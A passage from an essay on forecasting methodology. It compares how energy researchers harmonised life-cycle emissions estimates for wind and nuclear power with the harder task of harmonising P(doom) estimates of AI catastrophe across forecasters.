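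On a log scale, the full range of estimates for wind shrank by about 30%. In the 2023 study of AI risk, replacing existential catastrophe with the death of over 60% of people narrowed the gap between the groups' medians by about a third. The two figures are similar partly by coincidence, since the first compares extremes and the second compares medians. Still, in both cases a common definition removed a substantial part of the spread but left most of it.

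Harmonising P(doom) would be harder. Analysts can recalculate a turbine's emissions for a new capacity factor with simple arithmetic, but converting a probability of loss of control into a probability of extinction requires a belief about how many people would survive. Many published figures also lack the detail needed to convert them. The energy researchers had the same problem. *Life Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emissions of Nuclear Electricity Generation* reports that only 27 of 274 references on nuclear power supplied usable estimates.

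NREL's *Harmonization of Energy Generation Life Cycle Assessments (LCA)* (2010) warns analysts against removing every inconsistency between studies, and leaves them to decide which ones to adjust for their own question. Estimates of AI catastrophe could reasonably be adjusted to a common outcome and end date. Assuming that all forecasters expect the same share of takeovers to end in extinction would also narrow the spread, but it would hide one of their real disagreements.
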